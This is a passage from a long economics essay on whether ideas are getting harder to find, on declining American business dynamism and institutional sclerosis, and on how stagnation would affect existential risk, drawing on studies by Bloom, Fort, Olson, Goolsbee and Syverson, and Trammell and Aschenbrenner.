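| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% a year | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold | 3.0 to 5.3 |
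| US economy since the 1930s | TFP growth roughly halved | about 20-fold | about 3 |

With a β of 3, each time technology doubles, keeping up the same rate of growth takes eight times the research effort. Chips are the mildest case by this measure. Research on them has grown quickly, but chip density has doubled more than twenty times, and each doubling has needed only about 14 per cent more researchers. Crop yields and the economy as a whole have a much higher β because they have grown slowly.

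*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) objects that this method infers β without testing it. Bloom and colleagues assume that the idea production function is correct and look for the β that makes it fit. Since every industry and period can have its own β, the equation can fit almost any history in which research grew faster than output. Anything else that holds back output will then look like a shortage of ideas. The essay in Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who produce better seeds every year, which farmers do not buy because they have not heard of them or think them risky. Yields would stagnate, and the method would show a fall in the breeders' productivity even though they were doing as well as ever.

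### The slowdown since the 1970s

Productivity growth in rich countries began to slow about fifty years ago. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon estimates that American total factor productivity has grown about a third as fast since 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970. He thinks computers and the internet have mattered less than electricity, the car and the other great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Growth picked up from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, which economists usually credit to computers, and then slowed again.

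Some of the slowdown could be measurement error. Statisticians find it hard to value a free map or search engine, so official figures may miss much of what digital technology produces. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson tested whether this explained the slowdown that began around 2004. If it did, the slowdown should have been larger in countries that make or use more digital technology, but he found no such relationship. Fort and colleagues point out that many American companies now design products at home, make them abroad and book part of their profits there, so the sales of their American establishments understate what their research earns.

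However, mismeasurement makes little difference to the claim that research productivity has fallen. Slower TFP growth accounts for only a factor of about two in the 41-fold fall, and the growth of research effort accounts for the rest. Even if TFP were growing at twice the measured rate, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold.

### Counting patents

Fort and colleagues separately examine how many new ideas firms get from their research and how much firms grow when they have more ideas. They linked American patents to Census Bureau records on private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They use patents to count ideas, and they judge a patent's quality by how many citations it receives from other firms within five years and by whether it is a "breakthrough", meaning that its text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

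Patents per dollar of research, after adjusting for inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the middle of the 2010s. Citations per dollar also rose. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the boom in personal computers and the internet, fell back, and ended above where they began. (Asterisk reports a threefold rise in breakthroughs per dollar, taken from the 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*; the 2026 version makes only the weaker claim.)

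Earlier economists had found that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues also find a fall among companies listed on the stock market, whose patents per dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. But listed companies hold a shrinking share of American patents. The share held by manufacturers, which earlier work also often studied, fell from more than 70 per cent in the 1970s to 30 per cent in the 2010s. Studies limited to these groups therefore cover less and less of what American firms invent.

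The 1.5-fold rise also deserves some caution, because the ratio covers only firms in the government's research surveys. Those surveys concentrated on large manufacturers until 1992, then included more small firms and other industries. If the added firms tended to patent more per dollar, part of the rise would come from the change in the surveys rather than from better research.

The next test avoids some of this problem by following individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 per cent obtained about 2.5 per cent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase brought about 4.6 per cent more. Fort and colleagues repeated the test with other measures of research, such as laboratory payroll, and found that the response of patents to research was generally flat or rising.

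They then looked for a decline common to all firms by testing whether, over time, the average firm obtained fewer patents than its research would predict. In 15 of 18 versions the trend was flat, rising or mixed, and in two it clearly fell. One of those two was the most direct comparison, between patents granted and research spending, in which patents grew much more slowly than spending predicted. They treat this as some support for the view that patents are getting harder to obtain. The quality measures do not consistently show the same pattern.

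The link between a firm's patents and its growth has, if anything, become stronger. Growth in a firm's patent stock that was 10 percentage points faster was associated with growth in sales per worker that was 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The growth that patents do not predict has weakened. Patents predicted about 2 points of sales growth in each of the two five-year periods between 2007 and 2017, but other influences, apart from changes in employment, reduced growth by 3 points in the first period and 1 in the second. Fort and colleagues do not identify those influences, though they suspect that ideas now spread less easily between firms.

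All of this evidence relies on patents, which are an imperfect count of ideas. Firms keep many inventions secret, and scientific discoveries and better ways of organising work often go unpatented. Unpatented ideas could be getting scarcer even if patented ones are not. The patent office may also have become more willing to grant patents. Fort and colleagues allow for changes in patent policy when they estimate how firms respond to research spending, but the simple ratio of patents to dollars does not. Finally, their estimates are correlations. A promising new product may lead a firm to spend more on research, patent more and sell more.

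### Two meanings of "harder"

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest because they measure different things. Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of technology by research effort, while Fort and colleagues divide the number of new ideas by research effort. When λ equals 1 in the idea production function, the first ratio is proportional to A^(−β) and the second to A^(1−β). The table shows how each changes when the level of technology doubles.

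| β | New ideas per researcher | Growth per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as many | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 times as much |
| 1 | unchanged | half as much |
| 3 | a quarter as many | an eighth as much |

If patents are a fair count of ideas, a rise in patents per research dollar is hard to reconcile with a β of 3 but compatible with a β of one half. Even at one half, ideas get harder to find in the sense that matters for growth. New ideas keep arriving at a healthy rate, but each adds a smaller percentage to a larger stock.

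Fort and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate the flow of patents, not its growth rate. They add that the growth rate of the total stock of patents has risen since the 1970s, though with large swings. But real research spending roughly tripled over the period, so that growth rate would also have had to triple for growth per researcher to stay constant, and a rise alone does not show that it did.

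The remaining disagreement is about how much one idea is worth. A steady flow of patents would sustain steady growth if each raised productivity by the same percentage, but percentage growth would keep slowing if each added the same absolute amount. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, questioned why percentage growth should be the benchmark for "harder". Incomes compound in percentage terms, so Bloom's measure is the relevant one for forecasting growth, but it is a poor guide to whether scientists and engineers are doing their jobs less well.

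### Firms earn more from research

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity within firms is falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue that one would expect managers to notice such a decline and spend less on research, but companies have spent more. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a firm whose sales have doubled can rationally spend twice as much to obtain the same percentage improvement.

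Their measurements are more persuasive. Using census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, they estimate how much a plant's TFP rises when its parent firm does more research. Doubling a firm's research spending was associated with about 0.7 per cent higher TFP in the early years and about 1.3 per cent in the years after 2008. Under a common assumption about how quickly research loses its value, the return on an extra dollar of accumulated research rose from 8.8 per cent to 23.5 per cent a year. The return at least doubled under every assumption they tried.

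Firms would normally invest in research until its return fell to its cost, so returns this high need an explanation. Ando and colleagues find that interest rates fell sharply, tax treatment became more generous and scientists' pay slipped slightly relative to other pay. They conclude by elimination that research must now become obsolete faster, because rivals replace one another's products more quickly. An early example is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program launched in 1979, which soon faced more than 18 competitors and lost its lead to Lotus in 1983.

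Faster obsolescence would explain how every firm can do well from research while the economy grows slowly. When one company's spreadsheet displaces another's, the winner's gain is partly the loser's loss. The abstract of a later version of the paper by Ando and colleagues states that faster obsolescence slows the build-up of useful research and reduces its contribution to productivity growth. However, this explanation was inferred by ruling out others, so it depends on having considered all the plausible alternatives. TFP in these data is calculated from firms' revenue, so a firm that gains the power to charge more can look more productive. The response to research was about twice as large among market leaders, which would fit either obsolescence or pricing power.

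The essay in Asterisk builds on the evidence of Fort and colleagues to argue that ideas have become harder to sell. On this view, good inventions are as common as before, but the firms that make them no longer win customers from less productive rivals as they used to. If so, the problem lies in competition and the entry of new firms. The evidence of Fort and colleagues supports the claim about inventions more clearly than the claim about customers, since a firm's own patents predict its growth at least as well as they did forty years ago.

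### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

Other evidence concerns the kind of ideas that researchers produce. *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) examines 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index. For each paper, the index counts the later papers that cite it but none of its references (a), those that cite both (b), and those that cite only its references (c). The index is (a − b) / (a + b + c). It approaches 1 when a paper displaces the work it cites, and −1 when later papers always cite it alongside that work. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field.

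Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) traced most of this decline to gaps in the databases. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and the index is 1 as soon as anyone cites the paper. Such entries were common in the early decades and became rarer. If 20 papers in 100 have missing references and the other 80 score 0.01, the average is 0.21. If the number with missing references later falls to 2 in 100, the average drops to 0.03, although no paper has become less disruptive. When Holst and colleagues checked the original documents, they found that most of the papers with no listed references did have them. A plotting error had also hidden these entries from the published charts of the index.

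Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after removing these entries. They may well be right, but most of the dramatic fall that made the paper famous has disappeared, and the finding should carry little weight in an argument for stagnation. The breakthrough measure that Fort and colleagues use is based on the wording of patents rather than their references to earlier work, and it shows a boom and a bust instead of a steady decline.

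### Why discoveries might get harder

People who think ideas are getting harder to find usually give one of two reasons. The first is that a field has only so many simple experiments and obvious improvements, and once researchers have used these up, the harder ones are left. The second is the burden of knowledge, an idea due to the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the Empty Planet model). Each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, so inventors start later, specialise more narrowly and work in bigger teams. In a 2009 paper, he found that inventors were getting older at their first invention and that teams were growing. If a typical career started at 30 instead of 25 and ended at 60, and an invention took four people instead of two, each person would account for less than half as many inventions over a lifetime.

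Better teaching or better tools for searching the literature could lighten the burden of knowledge, but they cannot replace the easy discoveries that have already been made. New fields might provide more of them. The surge in breakthrough patents around the computer boom suggests that a new technology makes new easy discoveries possible, which are then gradually used up. Fort and colleagues also cite work on medicines which finds that chemists discover fewer new molecular building blocks but make up for it by combining old ones. Case studies of technologies like computer chips therefore need careful interpretation, because research productivity will fall within a mature technology even if new fields keep replacing old ones at a steady rate.

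Average research productivity may also have fallen because of who does research, even if ideas are no harder to find. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, and those who joined later may on average have been less suited to the work. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), whom Fort and colleagues discuss, argue that this kind of selection lowers the average productivity of researchers, but only temporarily. It would stop once the share stopped rising. *Something is getting harder to find but it's not ideas* notes that a gap between research inputs and growth does not by itself show anything about the nature of ideas.

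The pattern does not seem to be limited to the United States. According to Nintil, a blog on science and economics, Böing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to China and Germany and found declining research productivity in both. This makes explanations specific to American patent law or markets less likely, though the method still has the weakness of measuring ideas by output.

### Falling productivity and steady growth

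Research productivity can fall without causing stagnation, because a growing number of researchers can make up for the decline. Jones's theory predicts this decline whenever β is above zero. American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for a century and a half with roughly this combination of falling research productivity and more researchers.

How long this can go on depends on where the extra researchers come from. A 20-fold rise in effort since the 1930s is growth of nearly 4 per cent a year. With β at 3 and λ at 1, that supports technological growth of about 1.3 per cent. But the population grew by only about 1 per cent a year, so most of the new effort came from devoting a larger share of people and income to research. If that share stopped rising and the population kept growing at 1 per cent, technological growth would settle at 0.33 per cent a year, which would be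 a severe slowdown but not stagnation.

### What turns on the dispute

For the demographic argument, the value of β matters more than when world population peaks. If β were one half, which the patent evidence would allow, growth in the earlier example of a population shrinking by 1 per cent a year would take 195 years to fall below 0.1 per cent, instead of 118, and income per person would level off at 2.25 times today's level instead of 1.59. Income still reaches a ceiling in either case, so optimists about ideas have not refuted the Empty Planet result, only shown that stagnation could come later and at a higher income.

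The dispute matters more directly for the hope that AI will make up for a shortage of researchers. If that shortage is what limits growth, adding millions of artificial researchers is an obvious solution, although a β of 3 means that their number would have to keep multiplying. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that this could disappoint if something else limits growth. For example, ideas may spread slowly between firms, or established companies may use their political influence to hold off competitors, and more inventions would not fix either problem. (Goldschlag, a co-author of Fort's paper, works at the group.) The essay accepts that AI could raise growth in other ways, for instance by making some goods and services cheaper to provide.

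The estimates of Fort and colleagues imply that extra ideas would still raise growth. Over the forty years to 2017, patents predicted about 27 per cent of the sales growth of patenting firms, or nearly half a percentage point a year. Their latest estimate implies that a firm that did ten times as much research would obtain about three times as many patents. If AI led all these firms to do that much more research, and if the correlations held at such a scale, the firms would grow about one percentage point a year faster at first. That is a large gain compared with their actual growth of less than 2 per cent, but it is far from explosive growth. Other causes would still slow growth by as much as before, but they would not cancel the gain.

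The sum could be too low, because it counts what a firm gains from its own patents but not what others learn from them. It could also be too high. If Ando and colleagues are right about obsolescence, companies that all acquired AI researchers at once would make one another's products obsolete faster, and the economy would gain less than the firms' separate gains added together.

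## Business dynamism and institutional sclerosis

If a shortage of ideas is not the main constraint on growth, growth may depend more on how firms and governments use the ideas they have. Writers who worry about this usually point to declining business dynamism and growing institutional sclerosis. Business dynamism is the rate at which firms start, grow, shrink and close, and at which workers move between them. Institutional sclerosis is the build-up of interest groups, rules and veto points that makes change slower and more expensive. A country can suffer from either without the other. For example, cafés and software firms might open and close as fast as ever in a country where a new railway takes thirty years. Another country's government might build railways quickly but shield a few giant companies from all new competitors.

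### The long decline in American dynamism

The United States has the longest records. The economists Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin report that the share of firms with employees that were new fell from 13 per cent in 1979 to about 10 per cent in 2007, with declines in nearly every region and industry. Newman and Fikri of the Economic Innovation Group report that the share was 8.9 per cent in 2021, the highest since the Great Recession.

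The Congressional Research Service's *Is U.S. Entrepreneurship Declining?* (2024) counts about 487,000 start-ups in 1978 and 520,000 in 2022. The total number of firms grew faster, from about 4 million to 5.7 million, so start-ups became a smaller share of all firms. Young firms' share of jobs also fell. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues estimated in 2014 that firms up to five years old had about 18 per cent of jobs in the late 1980s and about 13 per cent just before the Great Recession.

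Another measure is the job reallocation rate, which is the number of jobs employers create plus the number they cut, divided by total employment. If a town has 100 jobs, and one employer adds 6 jobs while another cuts 5, the rate is 11 per cent, although total employment rises by only one. Decker and Haltiwanger (2023), in *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, put the yearly rate at about 32 per cent in the late 1990s and 24 per cent in 2017–19.

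*Firm Growth and Stagnation in the United States* uses Census records to track the growth of individual firms. Existing firms that expanded their workforce by more than about 130 per cent in a year fell from 3.8 per cent of all firms in 1978 to 2.0 per cent in 2021. The share with almost no change in employment rose from 28 to 37 per cent. Among the worst performers, the typical yearly loss of staff fell from 27 per cent in the late 1980s to 20 per cent in the 2010s. Workers may welcome that stability, but it also means fewer of them move from weak firms to strong ones.

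### Whether the boom since 2020 has lasted

Americans began applying to start businesses in much greater numbers during the pandemic, and the numbers have stayed high. Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, reports 501,609 applications in October 2026, compared with a monthly average of about 292,000 in 2018 and 2019. Only 6.8 per cent of the October applicants planned to pay wages.

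The number of applications that become employers has risen far less. The table lists yearly applications and the number of employer firms that grew out of them within four quarters. The Census Bureau tracks these formations, and the St Louis Fed publishes them in its FRED database as *Business Formations Within Four Quarters*.

| Year of application | Applications | Employer firms formed | Firms per 100 applications |
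|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.52 million | 281,000 | 8.0 |
| 2021 | 5.41 million | 317,000 | 5.9 |
| 2023 | 5.48 million | 292,000 | 5.3 |

Business applications were 56 per cent higher in 2023 than in 2019, but they produced only 4 per cent more new employers. In 2005, before the financial crisis, applications produced about 430,000 new employers, well above even the peak of the pandemic boom.

For later years there are only projections. FRED's *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters* shows about 28,200 a month for January to October 2026, 40 per cent more than in 2019. The projections have outpaced actual formations before, rising by 26 per cent between 2019 and 2023. If they are off by as much now as they were in 2023, applications made in 2026 will yield about 325,000 employers over a full year, 16 per cent more than in 2019 but a quarter fewer than in 2005.

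Counts of new establishments, or single places of business, look more impressive, but they include new branches of existing firms. Akbar Sadeghi, of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives 771,000 new establishments in 2019 and 1,054,000 in 2023. The Federal Reserve (2024) found that existing firms accounted for 45 per cent of new establishments in 2019 and 53 per cent in 2023. Together, these figures imply that new firms opened about 18 per cent more establishments in 2023 than in 2019, and existing firms about 60 per cent more. A Census working paper, *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026), reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million more establishments than the Census Bureau by 2023, partly because the Census Bureau leaves out many employers who care for elderly and disabled people.

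Decker and Haltiwanger found real growth in employer firms after 2020 and modest signs that activity was moving back towards young and small ones. They thought it too early to call this a lasting reversal, and later data on job reallocation support their caution. Sadeghi's quarterly reallocation rate, which is lower than the yearly rate because it covers shorter periods, peaked at 16.2 per cent in early 1998 and was about 11.8 per cent in 2019. It jumped during the pandemic but had fallen back to 11.6 per cent by early 2023. Job gains and losses in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) add up to 11.4 per cent for the last quarter of 2025.

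These measures could be missing a change, because they cover only businesses with employees. Marginal Revolution's *New Business Formation is Surging–Again* (2026) argues that one person with online payment services, automated bookkeeping and AI can now do what once took a small staff. Among businesses that use the payment company Stripe, those that joined in 2025 were about three times as likely to reach $1 million in revenue within a year as those that joined in 2019. Stripe's customers are not a sample of the whole economy, and AI cannot explain a boom in new businesses that began in 2020. AI could have contributed to the most recent growth, since O'Trakoun's *Application Accepted* (2026) shows business applications dipping in early 2025 and then climbing steeply. If one-person firms are taking customers from large companies, the effect would not appear in job reallocation and would have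 to show up in the productivity figures instead.

### Why dynamism fell

The best-supported explanation for the falling start-up rate is slower labour force growth. Suppose 8 per cent of firms close each year and the average firm keeps the same number of workers. If the labour force grows by 2.5 per cent a year, roughly its pace in the 1970s, the number of firms must grow as fast, so new firms must equal 10.5 per cent of the total. If the labour force grows by 0.5 per cent, new firms need to equal only 8.5 per cent. The start-up rate falls by two percentage points even though starting a firm is no harder.

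Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2024), in *Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit*, tested this by comparing states whose labour supply grew at different speeds, and concluded that slower labour supply growth explains roughly half of the decline in the start-up rate. Their earlier estimates were about two thirds in 2019 and about 60 per cent in a 2021 revision. Unlike most rival explanations, this one also accounts for why existing firms survive and grow at much the same rates for their age as before.

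Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania (2022) argue that a fall in the start-up rate leads to further falls. Fewer start-ups make the average firm older, and older firms are larger and less likely to close, so fewer new firms are needed. They find that the ageing of firms fully explains why large firms employ a growing share of workers. Peters and Walsh, in *Population Growth and Firm Dynamics* (2021), attribute a substantial share of the fall in firm entry to slower population growth, but only a little of the rise in markups, the gap between a firm's prices and its costs. In their model, slower population growth raises economic growth for almost two decades and lowers it after that.

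These studies weaken the case for stagnation in one respect, because listing falling fertility and declining dynamism as separate warning signs partly counts the same cause twice.

Demographic change explains about half of the decline, and it does not easily account for changes in how firms behave. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that when a firm becomes more productive than its rivals, it now hires fewer extra workers than it once did. The gap between the most and least productive firms has also widened. Both findings suggest that something is hindering the growth of successful firms.

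In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), Akcigit and Ates attribute the decline mainly to the slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. When followers can copy less, they fall further behind, and the leaders face less pressure to innovate. Newcomers see little chance of catching up, so fewer try. Akcigit and Ates built a model of this competition and compared four possible causes: lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies, higher costs of entry and weaker diffusion of knowledge. Weaker diffusion accounted for more of the changes than any other cause. But they infer weaker diffusion from its effects in the model rather than measuring how knowledge passes between firms. Their result cannot be added to the half that Karahan and colleagues attribute to labour supply, since each model leaves out the other's main cause.

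Other evidence fits their account. Decker and Haltiwanger cite work by Akcigit and Goldschlag showing that inventors have become more likely to join large, established firms, where they earn more and innovate less. A large firm has reason to hold back inventions that would compete with its own products.

Regulation is the popular explanation for declining dynamism, but the evidence for it is weak. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) found little or no connection between how heavily federal rules bear on an industry and how far its dynamism had fallen. Gutiérrez and Philippon disagree in *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019). They find that new firms moved into industries that promised high profits until about 2000, then largely stopped, and they blame lobbying and rules that burden small firms more than large ones. State and local rules, such as occupational licences, could also matter, but Goldschlag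 and Tabarrok measured only federal ones.

### Olson's theory of sclerosis

The American economist Mancur Olson set out a more general form of the idea that established groups block change in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He started from the problem of getting people to act together. Suppose five steelmakers would gain $100 million a year from a tariff, and lobbying for it costs $10 million. Each firm's share would be $20 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for all the lobbying. The tariff might cost 100 million consumers $1.50 each, which is too little for any of them to spend an afternoon fighting it. Small groups therefore organise more easily than large ones, and some large groups, such as consumers or the unemployed, never do.

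Even small groups need time to organize, because they have to find leaders and agree on who pays. Once formed, they seldom disband. A society that avoids invasion and revolution therefore accumulates more of these groups every decade.

Olson reasoned that if such a group earns 1 per cent of national income, it keeps everything it wins but bears only about 1 per cent of any damage to the economy. It therefore gains from a measure as long as the damage is less than a hundred times its winnings. A union federation that covers half the workforce would bear half the damage, and so has good reason to avoid causing it. Olson expected these broad organisations to do much less harm.

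So far the theory predicts only that a country with many narrow groups will be poorer than it could be. To explain slower growth, Olson added that such groups delay change. They decide slowly, and they resist new methods and competitors that would upset their bargains. Capital and workers then move too slowly to better uses. This last step matters most for an argument about stagnation and is also the hardest to test.

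### Tests of the theory

Olson tested his theory on the American states and found that those with a longer unbroken history since statehood had grown more slowly from the mid-1960s to the late 1970s. Kwang Choi found a similar pattern among rich industrial countries. Jac Heckelman reviewed about fifty statistical studies in 2007 and concluded that support was general but far from universal. Among the unfavourable results, Knack and Keefer (1997) found no sign that membership of unions, political parties and professional associations harmed growth in 29 market economies.

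Most of these tests use a society's age or its number of interest groups as a stand-in for the power of those groups, which nobody can observe directly. Age is a poor stand-in because long-stable countries also tend to be rich, and rich countries usually grow more slowly than poorer ones that can copy them.

Olson's best-known example has the same problem. Defeat and occupation broke up many organisations in Germany and Japan, while Britain's survived the war intact, and Britain then grew much more slowly. The table uses the historian Angus Maddison's estimates, which combine East and West Germany.

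| Country | Income per person in 1950 (US = 100) | Growth per person, 1950–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 | 8.1% a year |
| Germany | 41 | 5.0% a year |
| Sweden | 70 | 3.1% a year |
| Britain | 73 | 2.4% a year |
| Switzerland | 95 | 3.1% a year |

Economists commonly find that poorer economies close about 2 per cent of the gap with the richest each year. At that rate, catching up explains a little over a third of Germany's and Japan's growth lead over Britain. Both countries also began below their own pre-war income, Germany by about a fifth. If they could regain that level by repairing and reopening what they had, recovery and catching up together explain about two thirds of Germany's lead and 60 per cent of Japan's. The remainder is large enough for Olson's theory to be partly right, but other causes also contributed. Nearly half of Japan's workers and about a quarter of Germany's were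 still on farms around 1950, and moving them into factories raised output in a way that Britain no longer could.

Sweden and Switzerland are harder for Olson's theory to explain, because both had avoided war and revolution for longer than almost any other country, yet grew faster than Britain. Olson could answer that Swedish unions and employers' federations were broad enough to care about the whole economy, and that Swiss referendums made it hard for lobbies to win favours. These answers are plausible, but a theory that needs a separate explanation for each exception becomes difficult to refute. The theory fits the period from 1990 to 2007 better, when Britain grew faster than Germany and Japan, whose interest groups had had decades to re-form. But Britain had also curbed its unions and opened its markets in the 1980s, without a war.

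### The difficulty of building

Construction seems to be an example of institutional sclerosis, because almost every project needs permission from someone. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023), Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that output per construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970, while output per worker in the whole economy roughly doubled. They estimate that if construction productivity had instead grown by 1 per cent a year, overall American productivity would be about 10 per cent higher.

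The usual objection is that official statistics miss improvements in quality, so a house with better insulation and more bathrooms looks like a more expensive version of the old one. Garcia and Molloy, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that official figures do understate construction productivity growth for this reason. Correcting them turns the decline into something closer to slow growth, still well behind other industries. Goolsbee and Syverson also counted houses and floor space built per worker, which avoids price indices, and found no strong growth there either.

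D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) blame land-use rules for the plunge in homes built per worker after 1970. That figure had boomed between 1940 and 1970, so the industry is capable of progress. They argue that local controls keep projects small, which keeps builders small, and small builders have little reason to invest in new methods. This is persuasive because ordinary barriers to entry would instead leave the industry with a few large firms. However, Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) found that when incomes rose, American cities thought to have tight limits on building added as much housing as the others, with no greater rise in prices. If they are right, economists have misjudged either how tight the limits are or how much they matter.

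Brooks and Liscow, in *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), found that real spending per new mile of interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Wages and materials explain little of the increase, while rising incomes and house prices explain about half. They suspect that much of the rest comes from citizens' greater power to object through environmental reviews and lawsuits, though their evidence for this is only suggestive.

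Federal environmental reviews became much slower. In 1981 the White House Council on Environmental Quality advised that even large energy projects should need only about a year for a full environmental impact statement. Statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. Fewer than 1% of federal reviews require a full statement, and developers can arrange finance and engineering while they wait, so not all of that time is lost. But the delays heavily affect the power lines, mines and railways that other projects depend on.

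The largest estimates are for the effect of all federal rules combined. The Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 19,000 pages in 1949 to about 135,000 in 2005. Dawson and Seater (2013) compared its length with economic growth and concluded that regulation had reduced US growth by about two percentage points a year. They estimated that without this loss, output in 2011 would have been about $54 trillion instead of $15 trillion. That comes to over $170,000 a person, several times the income per person of any large country, including those with much lighter regulation. Page counts rose steadily, but so did many other things that might slow growth, and the method cannot separate their effects.

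Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020) produced a more credible estimate by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the rules that apply to each of 22 industries. They estimate that regulation slowed growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, and that the economy would have been about a quarter larger by 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. But the estimate rests on a model in which rules distort investment, and it gives every "must" equal weight. It also leaves out benefits that national income doesn't measure, such as cleaner air. Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the same kind of word count and found no link between regulation and falling dynamism, which is a good reason to treat the two trends separately.

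Several books published in 2025 drew on this research to argue that the United States has weak state capacity, the ability of a government to carry out its decisions. In *Abundance*, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that rules Americans wrote in the 1970s to stop harmful projects now stop useful ones too. Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* traces the problem to reformers who grew to distrust concentrated power and gave many people a veto. In *Breakneck*, Dan Wang contrasts a United States run by lawyers with a China run by engineers, who build quickly but also imposed the one-child policy.

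These accounts differ from Olson's. He described narrow groups that accumulate slowly and seek income for themselves, but building costs rose fairly suddenly, around 1970, and many of the objectors are residents or environmentalists with no money at stake. A burst of legislation fits that timing better than a slow accumulation of interest groups does. Legislators can amend those laws, so the problem may be less lasting than Olson's account implies.

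### Which trends are global, and which have reversed

Most rich countries have seen fewer new firms and less job movement. Calvino, Criscuolo and Verlhac (2020), in a study for the OECD, found both in most of the 18 countries they examined. This pattern is consistent with slower labour-force growth but not with purely American causes. The recent boom in business creation is less clearly shared. Axios (2026) describes it as setting the United States apart, while Marginal Revolution points to record business creation in France, driven mostly by one-person firms.

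Weak construction productivity growth is also widespread. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2017 that construction productivity had grown by 1 per cent a year worldwide over two decades, compared with 2.8 per cent for the whole economy. Extreme construction costs, however, are not widespread. New York University's Transit Costs Project found that the first phase of New York's Second Avenue subway cost 8 to 12 times as much as comparable lines in a group of countries including Italy, Sweden and Turkey. Sweden is as rich, stable and thoroughly organised as any country, so long peace does not inevitably lead to high costs.

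Each of these trends has moved in the opposite direction at some point, but for different reasons. Karahan and colleagues' longer data series shows the American start-up rate rising during the 1960s and 1970s, when labour force growth was accelerating. At current birth rates, only immigration could bring that acceleration back within the next few decades. Institutional constraints have loosened more readily. Between 1978 and 1980 Congress freed airlines and trucking companies from federal control of fares and routes, despite opposition from much of both industries, and it later abolished the agencies that had enforced it. By 2024 the median environmental impact statement took a little over two years. In 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what these statements must cover, and California exempted most new urban housing from its own environmental review law.

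## How dangerous a stagnant world would be

The argument for haste assumes that people would still be in danger if growth stopped, even without new technologies to threaten them. Stagnation would then be a state risk, and its size would depend on the level of technology at which progress stopped.

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that technological progress could stop at an unsustainable level. People might know how to engineer pathogens and build nuclear weapons but not how to defend against either. A world that had stopped in the 1920s would have faced a different problem, because it would have gone on burning fossil fuels with no solar panels or reactors to replace them.

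The *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future describe the danger of stagnation as "purely additive", because once growth resumed, people would still face every risk from later technologies. If a 500-year standstill carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and the technologies after it another 10 per cent, the total risk would be 14.5 per cent instead of 10. This holds only if the standstill leaves the later danger unchanged. If people used the five centuries to build better institutions, and so cut the later danger to 5 per cent, the total would be just under 10 per cent and the halt would not have increased the overall risk.

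### Adding up the hazard

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment fund focused on AI, model this concern. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, so their hazard rate excludes ordinary wars and pandemics.

In the simplest version, each level of technology has its own hazard rate, always above zero. Some inventions raise it, such as tools for engineering pathogens, and others lower it, such as faster vaccines. The cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). An X of 0.1 gives about a 90 per cent chance of survival, and an X of 1 gives about 37 per cent. If technology stops advancing permanently, the hazard rate stays constant, so X grows without limit and the chance of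 surviving indefinitely is zero.

For a world that keeps growing, the two economists add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. The risk at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time people spend there, and that time is shorter the faster technology is moving:

X = ∫ hazard(A) × (1 / speed of progress at A) dA

Suppose the world has to pass through three levels of technology, spending 50 years at each, with hazards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 per cent a year, and is safe afterwards. The total hazard, X, is then 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.225, and the chance of survival is 80 per cent. If technology moves twice as fast, people spend 25 years at each level, X halves, and the chance of survival rises to 89 per cent. People at the time would see the annual hazard triple after 25 years instead of 50, and might well blame growth, even though faster growth had reduced the total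 risk.

This result has limits. If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. A boom followed by a bust can add risk, because people reach a more dangerous level without getting past it any sooner. The result also requires a balanced speed-up, since bringing forward pathogen engineering but not vaccines would change the hazard at each level.

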